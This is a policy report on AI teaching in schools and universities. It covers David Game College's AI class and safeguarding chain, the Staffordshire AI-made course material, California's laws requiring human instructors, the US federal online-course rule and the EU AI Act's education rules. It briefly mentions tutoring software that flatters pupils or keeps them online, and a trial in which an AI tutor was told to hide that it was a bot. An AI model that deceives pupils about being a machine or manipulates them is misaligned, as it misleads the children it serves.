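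Arizona also has a voucher-type programme, which gives parents accounts to spend on education, and has approved Alpha campuses for school choice funding. State officials review what families buy. The Arizona Department of Education's *State board agrees to new ESA Parent Handbook* (2025) describes the aim as ensuring that taxpayers' money goes to appropriate educational purposes. Such a review can stop parents from spending the money on things unrelated to education, but it is a poor way to find out whether a child is learning.

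Pupil welfare gets the least attention on either route. When a North Carolina board member asked how remote pupils would get a healthy lunch, Price replied that this was the family's responsibility. The board didn't ask what a guide would do about a pupil who logged in every day but seemed frightened or exhausted. Neither an annual test nor an audit would detect that. A charter authority could require the school to name someone who contacts such a pupil the same day, and a voucher programme could make this a condition of payment.

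By September 2026, Arizona was the only state known to have approved one of the company's charter schools. The sole finalist in Texas's 2026 charter round came from another operator, according to Texas Education News' *One Charter Applicant Makes Morath's Final List* (2026). Voucher funding may soon grow, because the Texas comptroller has asked to double the programme to $2 billion, The Texas Tribune reports. In return, legislators could require every participating campus to publish its test results and the number of pupils who left before the test.

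## Two English cases of teaching by AI

American officials examined Alpha's plans before deciding whether it could open charter schools. In England, a registered private school can use AI to teach a class without anyone approving the method first, and inspectors later inspect the whole school. David Game College, a private school in the City of London, started an AI-taught class in September 2024 for pupils taking GCSEs, the national exams at 16. At the University of Staffordshire, students on a coding course worked out for themselves that AI had apparently made much of their teaching material.

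### A class with coaches instead of subject teachers

David Game College's *The Concept* set out the original plan, which was for "adaptive learning platforms" to teach all the core subjects. The platforms first test what a pupil knows, including material from earlier school years. They put the topics she has not mastered in order, keep testing her, and let her move on from each one once she has mastered it. If she struggles, they can direct her to extra material or answer her questions.

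According to Independent School Management's *London independent school opens AI classroom*, pupils study their weak topics early in the term and their strong ones towards the end. A pupil who is shaky on ratio and good at angles might study ratio in September and angles in December. This gives her the most time to come back to what she finds hard. But if she only guessed well on the angles questions, nobody may find out until December. Starting the year with her weakest topics could also discourage her, especially if she has already had a bad time at school.

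The learning coaches' job is to keep her going. They watch the data on each pupil's progress, help with study habits and run the afternoon workshops on skills such as debating. They also teach art and sex education, subjects where the college thought AI would be a problem. AFP's *UK's AI classroom without teachers sparks debate* (2025) describes them as qualified teachers who do not necessarily know the subjects the pupils are studying. One used to teach Latin, according to Chung's *UK School trials teacherless Classrooms*. Education Today's *London school launches UK’s first teacherless classroom* reports that the college chose its coaches partly through tests of verbal reasoning and emotional intelligence.

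A teaching qualification, which Alpha does not require of its guides, probably helps. A Latin teacher knows how to check whether a pupil has understood something, but may be unable to tell when the chemistry platform has explained something wrongly.

The college planned for 20 pupils and three coaches. In January 2025 AFP reported that the college had seven pupils and planned to have one coach look after them. Independent School Management quotes Chris McGovern of the Campaign for Real Education, a pressure group, as saying that schools may favour AI because it is cheaper. But the college charged parents £27,000 a year, over £10,000 more than the average British private school. Seven fees come to £189,000, which would pay for a coach and several part-time subject teachers.

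Rose Luckin, who researches AI in education at University College London, told AFP that few schools could copy such a high ratio of coaches to pupils. She wanted the college to try the model but asked how effective the AI tutor was and whether pupils would get enough "social learning". John Dalton, the co-principal and a biology teacher, called the pilot "a leap of faith". He also said the platforms could assess a pupil's knowledge more accurately than an average teacher could.

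Joseph, a pupil who tested the system, similarly said that a teacher with so many students cannot know each one's flaws, whereas the AI will find them. His complaint is fair for a class of thirty, but it supports small classes as much as AI, since a chemistry teacher with seven pupils would know their flaws by half-term.

### No separate exam results

The college said at the start that its pupils' progress would show in their final GCSE grades. The first class was due to sit its exams in summer 2025. That year's results announcement by David Game College (2025) covers all its GCSE pupils together:

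| Grades | David Game College | National average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 7 (the highest) | 35% | 21.9% |
| 9 to 4 (4 is a standard pass) | 80% | 67.4% |

The college has not published separate figures for the AI class, so the table is not evidence of how that class did. There may be a good reason for this, since grades for a class of seven could easily reveal how a particular child did.

Separate figures would also have shown little. Suppose the programme made no difference, and each of the seven had the national 67.4 per cent chance of a grade 4 or better in maths. Four or five would pass on average, but the chance of six or seven passing would be about 28 per cent, so a headline such as "86 per cent pass maths" could easily come from luck. Counting all five subjects gives 35 results, but they are not independent, because they come from the same seven people and a pupil who is good at physics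 is usually good at maths too.

The college also chose its pupils by interview and an online test, looking for "academic potential and desire to succeed", so a national average is a poor comparison. A better one would use the entry tests to match each pupil with pupils elsewhere who started at the same level, and would combine results over several years. Even then, a gain might come from having one adult for every seven pupils.

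The programme has continued and grown. David Game College's *10 Key Facts about the new GCSE AI Programme* describes the 2024 version, and the college's *GCSE and A Level AI Programme* describes the one starting in September 2026.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams | GCSEs | GCSEs and A levels, the exams at 18 |
| Length | One year | One year, or two |
| Core subjects | Platforms and coaches | Platforms, coaches, an AI tutor called Violet and subject teachers |
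| Afternoons | 500 hours of life skills | Over 300 hours of life skills and practical work |
| Fee for British pupils | £27,000 | £27,000, including tax |

The biggest change is that subject teachers have returned. They now run practical lessons and revision classes, mark practice exams and give pupils individual help as the exams approach. David Game College's *Revolutionising Education* lists "small class teaching" among the programme's features. The college does not explain the change, but practical needs may explain most of it, because science needs laboratory work and A levels demand more knowledge than a coach from another subject is likely to have.

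Whatever the reason, the class now has a check that, on paper, it lacked in 2024. A chemistry teacher who marks seven practice papers and finds the same odd mistake in four of them can ask where it came from. But much of this help comes shortly before the exams, by which time a pupil may have believed something false for months.

### The people responsible for a pupil's welfare

Some of these pupils need more care than most. The college expected applicants who had been home-schooled or had found it hard to stay in an ordinary school. It now recommends the programme for pupils with social, emotional and mental health needs.

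Safeguarding is a statutory duty for English schools. The Department for Education's *Keeping Children Safe in Education* sets out what this involves, and private schools must follow it too. Every school must have a designated safeguarding lead, a senior member of staff who leads on child protection. A coach who is worried about a pupil should immediately tell the lead or a deputy, one of whom should be available throughout the school day. The lead then decides whether to involve the council's social workers, the police or a doctor, though any member of staff can contact social services directly.

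The lead's duties include overseeing filtering and monitoring on the school's computers. Filtering blocks harmful material, and monitoring shows staff what pupils are looking for or writing. A school can buy both from a company, but it still has the duty to keep pupils safe.

Inspectors check these arrangements after the fact. The Independent Schools Inspectorate's *School inspection report* (2024) found that David Game College met all the standards, including those on safeguarding. Staff had training at least once a year and knew what to do when a pupil confided in them. Two members of the college's advisory council read the safeguarding logs several times a term. The inspectors also judged the filtering system suitable.

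The inspection took place from 8 to 10 October 2024, about two weeks after the AI class was due to start. The inspectors didn't mention the class in their report, even when praising the college's "innovative approaches to the curriculum". Five inspectors had two and a half days for a school of 257 pupils, and they may not have thought a few new pupils working at computers were important. The findings are good evidence that a worried coach at the college would know whom to tell, but they don't show what the platforms do when a pupil confides in them. In August 2026 this was still the most recent inspection on David Game College's *Latest Inspections* page.

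### From a message to a responsible adult

The Department for Education also publishes *Generative AI: Product Safety Standards*, which it strengthened in January 2026. They cover products that generate text or images, so they would apply to a conversational tutor but not to an older practice program that only picks the next question. The standards are guidance rather than law, and are mainly for the companies that make and supply the products. A school that buys a product that doesn't meet them has not automatically broken the law, but it would have to explain its decision if a pupil came to harm.

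The standards call for products to monitor use and to alert staff when a pupil looks for harmful material or seems to disclose a safeguarding problem. The 2026 version added protection against emotional dependence, so that a lonely pupil doesn't treat the software as a friend. It also opposes manipulation, such as flattering pupils or pressing them to stay online. A company that sells a chatbot may profit from both, so a school is right to ask about them before buying. A name like Violet is fairly harmless by itself, but it makes the software seem slightly more like a person.

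Noticing distress in what a pupil types is also different from reading emotions in her face or voice, which the European Union largely bans AI from doing in schools.

Suppose a 15-year-old is working through a chemistry unit and types to her AI tutor that she has been cutting herself again. This is how the message should reach someone who can help:

| Step | What should happen | Where it can fail |
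|---|---|---|
| 1. She writes it | She uses a system the school monitors | She tells a chatbot on her own phone |
| 2. The software recognises it | It treats the message as a possible disclosure | She writes in slang, or only hints at it |
| 3. The software replies | It responds kindly, urges her to talk to an adult and doesn't promise secrecy | It cheers her up and returns to chemistry |
| 4. The school gets an alert | The alert goes straight to the safeguarding lead and a deputy | It goes to a technician, or into a weekly report |
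| 5. An adult reads it | Someone finds her that day | It is nine in the evening, or the lead has 40 other alerts |
| 6. The lead acts | The lead talks to her, gets medical help if she needs it and decides whom to tell | The lead treats it as a bad mood |
| 7. Someone follows up | Staff record the concern and check on her | Everyone assumes that someone else is doing it |

English is an additional language for 221 of the college's 257 pupils, and a distressed teenager may switch to her first language. Software trained mainly on English disclosures may then miss a disclosure that a friend would understand. A school could test this by having staff type invented disclosures in several languages and checking which ones produce an alert.

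The AI's reply matters even when the alert works, because it may affect whether the student says anything more. In the Tsinghua project's example of emotional support, a student who typed that she was useless got encouragement and a joke about smart home assistants. In a school, the reply needs to direct the student to a person who can help.

False alarms are the main reason step 5 would fail. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 pupils send 100 messages each a week, and ten of the 100,000 messages are real disclosures. The software catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, perhaps because a pupil is writing about *Romeo and Juliet*. The safeguarding lead then gets about 109 alerts a week, of which nine are real. That is more than 20 every school day, and after a month she may start to skim them. If the company makes the software less sensitive, she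 will get fewer false alarms, but the software will miss more real disclosures.

At the same rates, a class of seven would produce less than one false alarm a week, and the lead could look into all of them. The coach may also notice signs that the software cannot detect, such as a girl keeping her sleeves down in June or no longer eating with the others. The college says that each pupil also meets a mentor at least once a week. This is probably the strongest part of its design, and it depends on the staffing that Luckin thinks few schools could copy.

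Evening messages are the hardest case. The guidance requires someone to be available during school hours, but a tutor that pupils can use at home will also receive messages at eleven at night. A school should decide beforehand who gets alerts about these messages. If nobody will see them until morning, the school should either tell pupils this and have the software give them an emergency contact, or switch the tutor off at night.

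If the chain fails, responsibility starts with the school. As the college's proprietor and chair of governors, David Game must make sure that it meets the national standards. If a private school does not meet them, the Department for Education can require a plan to fix the problems and ultimately remove the school from the register. The software company may also have broken its contract with the school, but the pupil and her parents are not parties to that contract and may never have seen it.

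### AI slides and voices at Staffordshire

The students at Staffordshire were adults, and they complained about the teaching. The Guardian reported in November 2025 that 41 students on a government-funded apprenticeship programme had learned coding from material that seemed to be AI-generated. Apprentices on such programmes work for an employer while studying.

Later accounts of that report differ about how much of the teaching AI did. Wilkins, in *College Students Furious When Their Course Is Taught by AI*, writes that an LLM had been the main teacher for two years. Semafor's *UK college students raise concerns over AI-generated coursework* (2025) mentions slides in a coding class, sometimes read by an AI voice. The narrower account is probably safer, since the course had a human lecturer, to whom one of the students complained directly. Slides with a synthetic voice also can't decide what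 to do next, so they are not an AI teacher agent. The university seems to have used AI to make much of the material and deliver some of it.

The students noticed American spellings, odd file names and a lot of "generic, surface level information". In one video, the narrator began in a British accent and suddenly switched to a Spanish one. The switch suggests that nobody had watched the video to the end before students saw it, though it doesn't prove that the content was wrong. Checking an hour-long video takes an hour, which is only about a minute and a half for each of the 41 students.

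The students were also angry that the university's rules forbid them to outsource their academic work to AI when, as one told his lecturer, "we're being taught by an AI". This double standard is less hypocritical than it sounds, because a student's essay is supposed to show what the student can do, while a lecturer's slides aren't marked and a lecturer may also use a textbook that someone else wrote. The objection to poor content is much stronger. James, the student Wilkins quotes, feared that he had "used up two years" on a course made as cheaply as possible, and he felt too far into his career to start again.

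The university kept the material after students complained. Digital Watch's *AI teaching leaves Staffordshire students frustrated* reports that the university defended its use of AI as responsible, ethical and supportive of academic standards. Wilkins adds that it had published a framework for academics who use AI automation. Neither response addresses the accents. A general policy can permit AI slides, but someone still has to check the quality of these slides.

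No refund, apology or ruling has become public. The next outside judgement was favourable to the university. The University of Staffordshire announced that Ofsted, the government's education inspectorate in England, had visited in February 2026 and rated its apprenticeships "strong standard" for curriculum and teaching. Only one other of the seven apprenticeship providers covered in the *Higher Education Ofsted Inspection Report Summary* (2026) got the same grade for teaching. The summary is by UVAC, which represents universities that offer vocational courses.

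The grade does not settle the students' complaint. Saunders (2026), in *Our Ofsted inspection experience*, describes the visit from the university's side. Six inspectors spent four days on provision for about 2,100 apprentices on 18 types of apprenticeship. They started with five types and added three more, favouring those with many learners and a representative range. They watched teaching, talked to apprentices and employers, and read teaching materials for these eight types. The 41 students were about 2 per cent of all the apprentices. The inspectors may have looked at their course, since UVAC's summary mentions Staffordshire's digital apprentices attending hackathons, but neither Saunders nor the university mentions AI-made material. According to Saunders, the inspectors looked for consistency rather than "pockets of performance". That is a sensible way to grade a university, but it means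 one bad module can have little effect on the result.

### What a student can claim

A student can only object to AI teaching if she knows about it. English law has no general rule that a lecturer must label AI-made slides, but some universities ask for openness. The University of Liverpool's *Golden rules* tell staff to be open with students about their use of AI and always to verify its output, especially for teaching. Checking would have helped more than disclosure at Staffordshire, because a label on the video would not have fixed the narration. The most useful notice would state what the AI did, who checked it and where to report a mistake.

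Consumer law gives students some right to information before they enrol. *Protecting students as consumers* (2023), from the Office for Students, England's higher education regulator, explains that the law's principles cover students at universities and colleges in England. A university should not mislead applicants about important features of a course, including how it will be taught. If the prospectus promised live lectures by experienced programmers and students got synthetic voices, they would have a good argument that the university misled them, but a weaker one if it promised only "online learning materials".

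The law also requires a university to teach with reasonable care and skill. A student who paid for a badly taught module could ask the university to teach it again properly or, failing that, to reduce the price. At the maximum fee for most home undergraduates in 2025–26, £9,535 a year, a module that makes up a sixth of the year costs about £1,590. A student who could show that half of the module was worthless might ask for about £795. Few students would want to go to court for that amount against a university that is still marking their work.

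The usual, cheaper route is to complain to the university first. If she is dissatisfied with its final answer, she can go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the free ombudsman for students in England and Wales. The OIA can recommend an apology, a refund or compensation, but it can't overrule academic judgement, and a complaint that the slides were too simple may count as a challenge to that judgement. It would be better to complain that the university didn't provide the teaching described in its handbook, or that it ignored errors students had reported, and to keep the slides and emails as evidence.

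Hardly anyone has tested this route for AI teaching. According to the OIA's *Complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct*, almost all the complaints it has received about AI came from students in misconduct proceedings, and even those have been few. Students who might be expelled have a strong reason to appeal, while a student who finds an AI lecture dull is more likely to look for a better explanation online.

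The Staffordshire apprentices couldn't seek a refund, because apprentices don't pay tuition fees. They could still complain to the OIA and ask for better teaching or compensation for the disruption. They could also go to their employers, who agreed the training with the university and could send next year's apprentices elsewhere. A university may respond faster to pressure from employers than to complaints from 41 students.

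A student at Northeastern University in Boston asked for her money back after discovering that a professor had used ChatGPT, as Semafor notes. The New York Times reported in 2025 that she wanted more than $8,000, the price of one business class, and that the university refused. Like the Staffordshire students, she objected to a teacher using tools that students could not freely use. Her professor still taught the class, so a full refund was a lot to ask. The Staffordshire students seem to have lost more of their human teaching, but they had less to bargain with because they had no fee to reclaim.

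## California's laws requiring a human instructor

The Staffordshire course had a human lecturer, but students still complained that AI was teaching them. Since 2024, California has passed four laws to reserve teaching posts for humans. The laws specify who can hold a post but not how much of the teaching that person must do.

The first, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill (AB) No. 2370* (2024), applies to community colleges, which offer two-year degrees and job training. It added one sentence to the state's Education Code, as section 87359.2. That sentence requires the instructor of record for a course to be "a person who meets the minimum qualifications" for faculty, or the alternative qualifications that the colleges' rules allow.

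Instructors in many subjects need a master's degree. In many vocational subjects, they can qualify with a bachelor's degree and two years of relevant work, or a two-year associate degree and six years of work. The California Assembly Committee on Higher Education's staff analysis, *AB 2370* (2024), noted that these rules had never specified that an instructor must be a person.

Sabrina Cervantes, a Democratic legislator, wrote the bill with the Faculty Association of California Community Colleges (FACCC), which proposed it. Inside Higher Ed reported that one of the association's committees came up with the idea in September 2023. The association's president, Wendy Brill-Wynkoop, feared that a tight state budget would make AI tempting, though she did not think anyone was plotting to get rid of lecturers. In April 2024, a dean at Boston University suggested that faculty use AI to help with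 discussions, labs and feedback during a graduate student strike.

No legislator voted against the bill, and the Assembly committee had no opposition on file. Larry Galizio, who led the Community College League of California, told Inside Higher Ed that the bill "almost essentially reaffirms the status quo."

AB 2370 does not mention AI, grading or tutoring. *Cervantes Bill to Protect Community College Faculty from Encroachment by Artificial Intelligence*, from the Office of Assemblymember Sabrina Cervantes, says colleges may still use AI to support faculty in course development, grading and tutoring. That is a reasonable inference, since the law doesn't forbid these uses, but the law doesn't limit them either.

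Some commentary makes AB 2370 sound much stronger than it is. An article in Faculty Focus places the law in section 87709 and says it "explicitly prohibits using AI to replace faculty" in instruction and regular interaction with students. The enacted text has a different section number and contains no such ban. According to the article's closing note, ChatGPT and Claude helped with ideas and drafting, which may or may not explain the mistake. A lecturer who relied on the article would wrongly think that AB 2370 gives students a legal right to human teaching.

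### Three more laws

| Law | Applies to | Signed | In force | Votes in the full houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2370 | Community colleges | 2 July 2024 | 1 January 2025 | None against |
| SB 241 | Community colleges | 1 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Assembly 78–1, Senate 40–0 |
| AB 2148 | Public schools | 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Senate 37–0 |
| SB 928 | California State University | 27 August 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Assembly 74–0, Senate 37–0 |

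Senate Bill (SB) 241, also by Cervantes, passed with one vote against it, as LegiScan's *CA SB241* (2025) records. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 241* (2025) keeps the sentence on instructors of record and adds a list of 11 posts that only qualified people may hold. The list includes instructors and some of the people who look after students' welfare, such as counselors, health supervisors and staff who support disabled students. But the bill doesn't require a college to employ any particular number of them, so a college could leave a counselor's post empty and give students a chatbot instead.

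The new requirement is very weak for some posts. In the California Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 241* (2025), staff point out that three of the listed positions, including chief administrative officer, have no minimum qualifications beyond a certificate that no longer exists, so the rules require little else of candidates than that they be human.

The same committee suggested a clause saying that the law does not stop staff from using AI tools to assist in running a college or "in providing services" to students. Colleges were already using AI to detect fraudulent applications and to help students apply for financial aid, and the clause makes clear that they can continue. It could also help a college defend AI lessons, since teaching is arguably a service to students.

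SB 928 extends the approach to the 22 campuses of California State University. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 928* (2026), the instructor of record and every "faculty employee" must be a human who meets the qualifications the university's trustees set. Faculty employees include professors, lecturers, librarians, counselors and coaches.

Cervantes introduced SB 928 after the university signed a contract of about $17 million with OpenAI to give staff and students ChatGPT. She complained that the university had signed it without the faculty's consent. According to the California Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *SB 928* (2026), the university has since extended the contract for three years at $13 million a year. The law doesn't affect that agreement and includes a clause allowing AI tools.

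AB 2148, by Al Muratsuchi, began as a much broader bill that would have let teachers refuse to use educational technology and stopped employers from disciplining them based on information from AI. An association of small school districts objected that schools need staff to use their systems for attendance, grades and messages to parents. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Education noted in *AB 2148* (2026), among other problems, that a teacher who switched off the software might deprive a disabled pupil of something in their education plan.

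Legislators removed those provisions. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2148* (2026), only defines a public school employee and a contractor working in a public school as a "natural person", the legal term for a human being rather than a company. It has no rule about qualifications or instructors of record. The California Senate Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026) describes the narrowed bill as mainly "a statement of legislative intent".

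The contractor definition probably means that the individuals a contractor sends to work in a school must be human, which would not stop the school from buying an AI teacher. Read literally, the definition would exclude companies that sell services to schools, such as catering firms, but legislators are very unlikely to have intended that.

The California Federation of Teachers supported the broader version of the bill. It told the Assembly committee that technology had replaced every teacher at two private Alpha School campuses in the state, and that legislators should ensure that this model "never reaches public schools". The final law does not ensure this. Alpha's guides are natural persons, so a charter school could comply with AB 2148 by employing guides while software did the teaching. Laws on teaching credentials might still prevent this, and certification has worried charter authorities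 elsewhere. The law does not cover private schools.

### The federal rule on online courses

A federal rule comes closer to requiring that a human teach. For an online course to count as distance education for student grants and loans, it must support "regular and substantive interaction" between students and an instructor. eCFR's *§ 600.2 Definitions* (2026), the government's online copy of the regulation, defines each part:

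- An **instructor** is an individual responsible for delivering course content who meets the qualifications set by the college's accrediting agency, the body that approves colleges.
- **Substantive** interaction engages students in teaching, learning and assessment. It must also include at least two of five activities: direct instruction, feedback on coursework, answering questions about the content, leading a group discussion, or another activity the accrediting agency has approved.
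- **Regular** interaction means that students have predictable, scheduled opportunities for it, in proportion to the length and content of the course. The college must also monitor their engagement and success, and an instructor must promptly contact students who need help or ask for it.

A course without such interaction may be a correspondence course, which does not count as distance education. Third Way's *Aiming for Innovation and Student Protections in College Accreditation* gives a modern example in which students watch recorded lectures and take automatically marked quizzes but cannot ask a professor a question.

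An AI teacher agent can now do the first four activities on the list, but its dialogue still does not count as interaction with an instructor. The Department of Education explained in 2020 that interactions with machines that do not involve an instructor would "not qualify" (quoted in WCET's *Teaching in a Jetsons World*, 2024). WCET, an association for digital learning, warns that colleges that break the rule can face large fines, have to repay student aid or, in the worst cases, lose access to it.

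A student's dialogue with an AI counts as "academic engagement", the regulation's term for active participation in a course, which includes interactive computer-assisted instruction. In distance-education programmes that measure study in clock hours, time with software can also count towards attendance if the software records it. Conversation with an AI can therefore help to show that a student is studying, but the college must show separately that a human instructor is interacting with her.

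This definition was in force in June 2026, and the federal accreditation rule issued that October does not appear to change it. The August draft of the rule, *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (U.S. Department of Education, 2026), does not list § 600.2 among the sections to amend. *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that the department made "no substantive changes" to that draft.

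The October rule may also affect how colleges staff AI-taught courses. According to Dowd (2026), the August version largely kept the May draft summarised in ACE's *The U.S. Department of Education’s Proposal on Accreditation* (2026). Under that draft, accrediting agencies would check that a college has enough qualified instructors, regularly evaluates their performance and can adjust its staffing when its finances change. A college short of money could cite the need to adjust staffing to defend having one professor for a very large AI-taught course, while its accrediting agency could object that the course lacks enough qualified instructors.

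### One professor, 2,000 students and an AI

Suppose a college names a qualified professor as the instructor of record for an online course with 2,000 students. An AI delivers every lesson, sets the pace, answers questions and marks the work. The professor signs the grades but has no contact with students. In the table, the example for AB 2148 is a public school with a similar arrangement and one human teacher.

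| Rule | Forbids | Permits | Leaves unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 2370 | Naming the AI as instructor of record | Naming one professor for all 2,000 students | What she must do herself |
| SB 241 | Giving an AI the post of instructor or counselor | AI tools that assist staff | Whether an AI that teaches every lesson is only assisting |
| SB 928, from 2027 | Giving an AI a faculty post | AI tools that assist employees | The same question as under SB 241 |
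| AB 2148, from 2027 | Treating the AI as an employee | AI lessons in a school with human staff | What the contractor definition means for companies that sell AI teaching |
| Federal rule | Counting the AI's dialogue as the professor's | AI lessons, if she also interacts with students | How much contact 2,000 students need |

Under SB 241, the dispute would be about the word "instructor". The college would argue that the professor is the instructor and the AI is her tool. A student could reply that software that teaches every lesson isn't assisting the professor. The Assembly committee's account of AB 2370 supports the student, because it describes the law as reaffirming support for human interaction in instruction. But legislators could easily have written that a human must teach, and they did not, so on the text alone the college probably has the better argument.

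The course would fail the federal test because the professor never interacts with the students. The college could still run it, but not as distance education for student aid. It could fix part of the problem cheaply by having her teach a live online class for an hour every week, with half the time for questions. That would cover two of the five activities. Few of the 2,000 students would get to ask a question, but the rule requires only a scheduled opportunity in proportion to the course, and it is debatable whether one crowded hour is enough.

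The duty to contact students who need help would take much longer. Suppose each such student needs ten minutes of the professor's time.

| Share of students who need help in a week | Students | Professor's time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| 5% | 100 | 16 hours 40 minutes |
| 15% | 300 | 50 hours |

At 15 per cent, the college would need a second instructor. Teaching assistants could share this duty only if they met the accrediting agency's qualifications. The rule does not specify who must do the monitoring, so software could do it, but a human instructor would have to respond. The monitoring would also miss students who show no sign of needing help. Because it is academic, a frightened student with good marks might not be contacted by anyone.

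The federal test applies only when students are separated from their instructor, so an American college that copied IISc's class, with the professor in the room, would not have to meet it. None of California's four laws covers the University of California or private colleges, but the federal rule applies to them if they offer online courses as distance education for student aid purposes.

### Do the laws protect students, jobs or neither?

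The unions' case concerns both education and working conditions. FACCC told the Assembly committee that teaching requires interpersonal skill and expertise that machines can't replicate. It also feared that colleges would use AI to cut costs, undermining pay and lecturers' control over what they teach. Margarita Berta-Ávila, president of the California State University faculty union, argues that students need "real educators who know them, challenge them, and invest in their growth" (Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes, *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*).

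Students in the Beijing trial and in StudentBench did about as well or better with an AI, so the evidence doesn't support the claim that machines can't do the teaching. The unions have a stronger argument when they say that students need somebody who knows them. Pupils in Tennessee mostly ignored their AI tutor, and a community college student with a job and two children may also need somebody to notice when she stops coming, which the laws don't guarantee. Brill-Wynkoop said AB 2370 ensures that students "will always have access to a qualified instructor", but a student who shares one with 1,999 others may get little of that instructor's attention.

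Critics can fairly say that the laws are meant to protect jobs, because the laws' supporters said so. Cervantes wanted to protect all faculty jobs in the community colleges, and the unions behind SB 928 called it "essential to protect jobs". This is an acceptable aim. Legislators protect workers in other industries, and a lecturer who fears for her job may be less willing to report that the AI is teaching badly.

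The laws do little to protect jobs, though. A college that normally teaches 2,000 students in classes of 30 needs about 67 classes, which is work for 13 or 14 full-time lecturers teaching five classes each, while AB 2370 requires only one instructor. A union agreement that limited the number of students per instructor would save far more jobs, and the Assembly committee's staff asked whether colleges and unions should bargain over AI locally instead.

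A more serious objection is that such laws can worsen a teacher shortage. If a rural college can't find a qualified physics instructor, it can't offer the course with an AI alone, even if its students would otherwise learn no physics. This would matter even more in a place like Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. Supporters can reply that California accepts alternative qualifications and requires only one instructor per course, who could work remotely with hundreds of students. That answers the shortage objection well, but the same leniency lets a college replace a dozen lecturers with one.

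One objection is that a name on a form doesn't guarantee oversight. Ben Green's criticism of oversight policies applies here, because a professor responsible for 2,000 students could not read what the AI tells them. She could become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for the AI's mistakes despite having little control over them.

Naming a professor as the instructor still has some value, because students know where to complain and the college can't claim that nobody was responsible for the course. The professor can also refuse to sign, though the college may find a colleague who will.

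California could strengthen the role of the instructor of record by amending section 87359.2 again. It could require that the instructor be able to correct or stop the AI, and that the college pay for enough instructor time to supervise it. At ten minutes per student each week, a course of 2,000 students would need about 333 hours a week, or more than eight full-time instructors. That would protect most of the jobs as well as the students, but it would make the instructor shortage much worse, because a college that can't find one qualified physicist is unlikely to find eight.

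## The European Union's AI Act and systems that steer learning

California's laws require a human to hold an instructor's post but do not specify what that person must do. The European Union's AI Act leaves staffing to schools but lists what a person overseeing certain AI systems must be able to do. It divides the other duties between the provider, which makes the system, and the deployer, here the school or university using it.

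The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses outright and places heavy duties on "high-risk" systems. Some other systems only come with transparency duties, such as letting people know that they are dealing with an AI, and most software, such as a spell-checker, has no specific duties. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, reproduces the four that concern education:

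| Point | What the system is for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 3(a) | Deciding admission, or assigning people to institutions | Software that evaluates university applications |
| 3(b) | Evaluating learning outcomes | Software that marks exams |
| 3(c) | Assessing the level of education a person will receive or can access | A placement test that puts a new pupil in the beginners' class |
| 3(d) | Monitoring students for cheating during tests | Software that watches exam candidates through a webcam |

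Point 3(b) matters most for an AI teacher agent. It covers systems that "evaluate learning outcomes, including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process".

### A quiz that sets the pace

Suppose an agent teaches a 13-year-old linear equations, asks her ten questions and decides from her answers whether she moves on to quadratic equations. The agent evaluates what she has learned and uses the result to steer her learning, so it is high-risk on a plain reading of point 3(b).

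The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives point 3(b) a narrower scope. It distinguishes summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification or comes at the end of a formal unit of study, from formative evaluation, which goes on throughout a course to help the student improve. Only summative evaluation would make a system high-risk under this point. Software that adjusts the difficulty of exercises would fall outside point 3(b), as would a learning companion for pupils with autism, dyslexia or ADHD, even though it adjusts the pace.

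But the Commission then seems to treat some pacing agents as high-risk under point 3(c), where it includes systems that use a student's current knowledge to choose "the most suitable level of course, programme, or training module" to follow next. An agent that picks an easier exercise is therefore not high-risk, but one that decides the girl is ready for quadratics probably is. The classification depends largely on what counts as a module, which the Commission does not define, and a company could divide the same algebra course into three modules or thirty "activities".

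| What the agent does | Probable class under the draft | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Lectures and answers questions | Not high-risk | It evaluates nobody |
| Quizzes a pupil and picks harder or easier exercises | Not high-risk | The evaluation is formative |
| Quizzes a pupil and chooses her next module | High-risk | It assesses her level, point 3(c) |
| Gives quiz marks that count towards a grade | High-risk | The evaluation is summative, point 3(b) |

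MAIC's manager agent would probably not be high-risk, because it turns the page without receiving any quiz results. Oddly, the Act could impose far more duties for an agent that checks whether a student has understood before it moves on than for one that doesn't.

CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance* reports that the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, wants the Commission to treat formative assessment as high-risk too, because it can greatly influence what students learn. Small decisions add up even when none is final. If an agent needlessly holds a pupil back for one day on each of ten topics, she ends the term two school weeks behind. The e-Assessment Association's *Not all AI in assessment is high risk* argues, by contrast, that AI in assessment is "not a single use case" and that regulators should distinguish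 between its many uses.

The group has the better argument on the text, since formative evaluation is mostly meant to steer a pupil's learning. The Commission has a good practical argument, because one badly chosen exercise does little harm and the full set of duties might drive small companies out of the market. However, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

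A company can't avoid the high-risk class by putting the quiz in one program and the pacing in another, because the Commission would assess the combination as a single system. Adding a human who approves each decision doesn't avoid it either. The classification depends on the purpose the provider intends. A tutoring app that a pupil chooses to use at home is outside the class, unless it leads to a recognised credential.

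The high-risk rules would not require anyone to check the explanations of an agent that only lectures and answers questions, but its maker still has transparency duties. Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to inform people that they are interacting with an AI, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* explains. They must also add machine-readable marks to the agent's lectures and answers so that other software can detect where they came from. In the Eedi trial, where human tutors approved the messages, LearnLM was instructed to hide that it was a bot. A European school could hardly use those instructions if no tutor were approving the messages.

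### Minor tasks and the profiling rule

A system with a purpose listed in Annex III can still escape the high-risk class under Article 6(3) if it meets one of four conditions. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives examples of each:

- **A narrow procedural task:** calculating a pupil's average from marks already given
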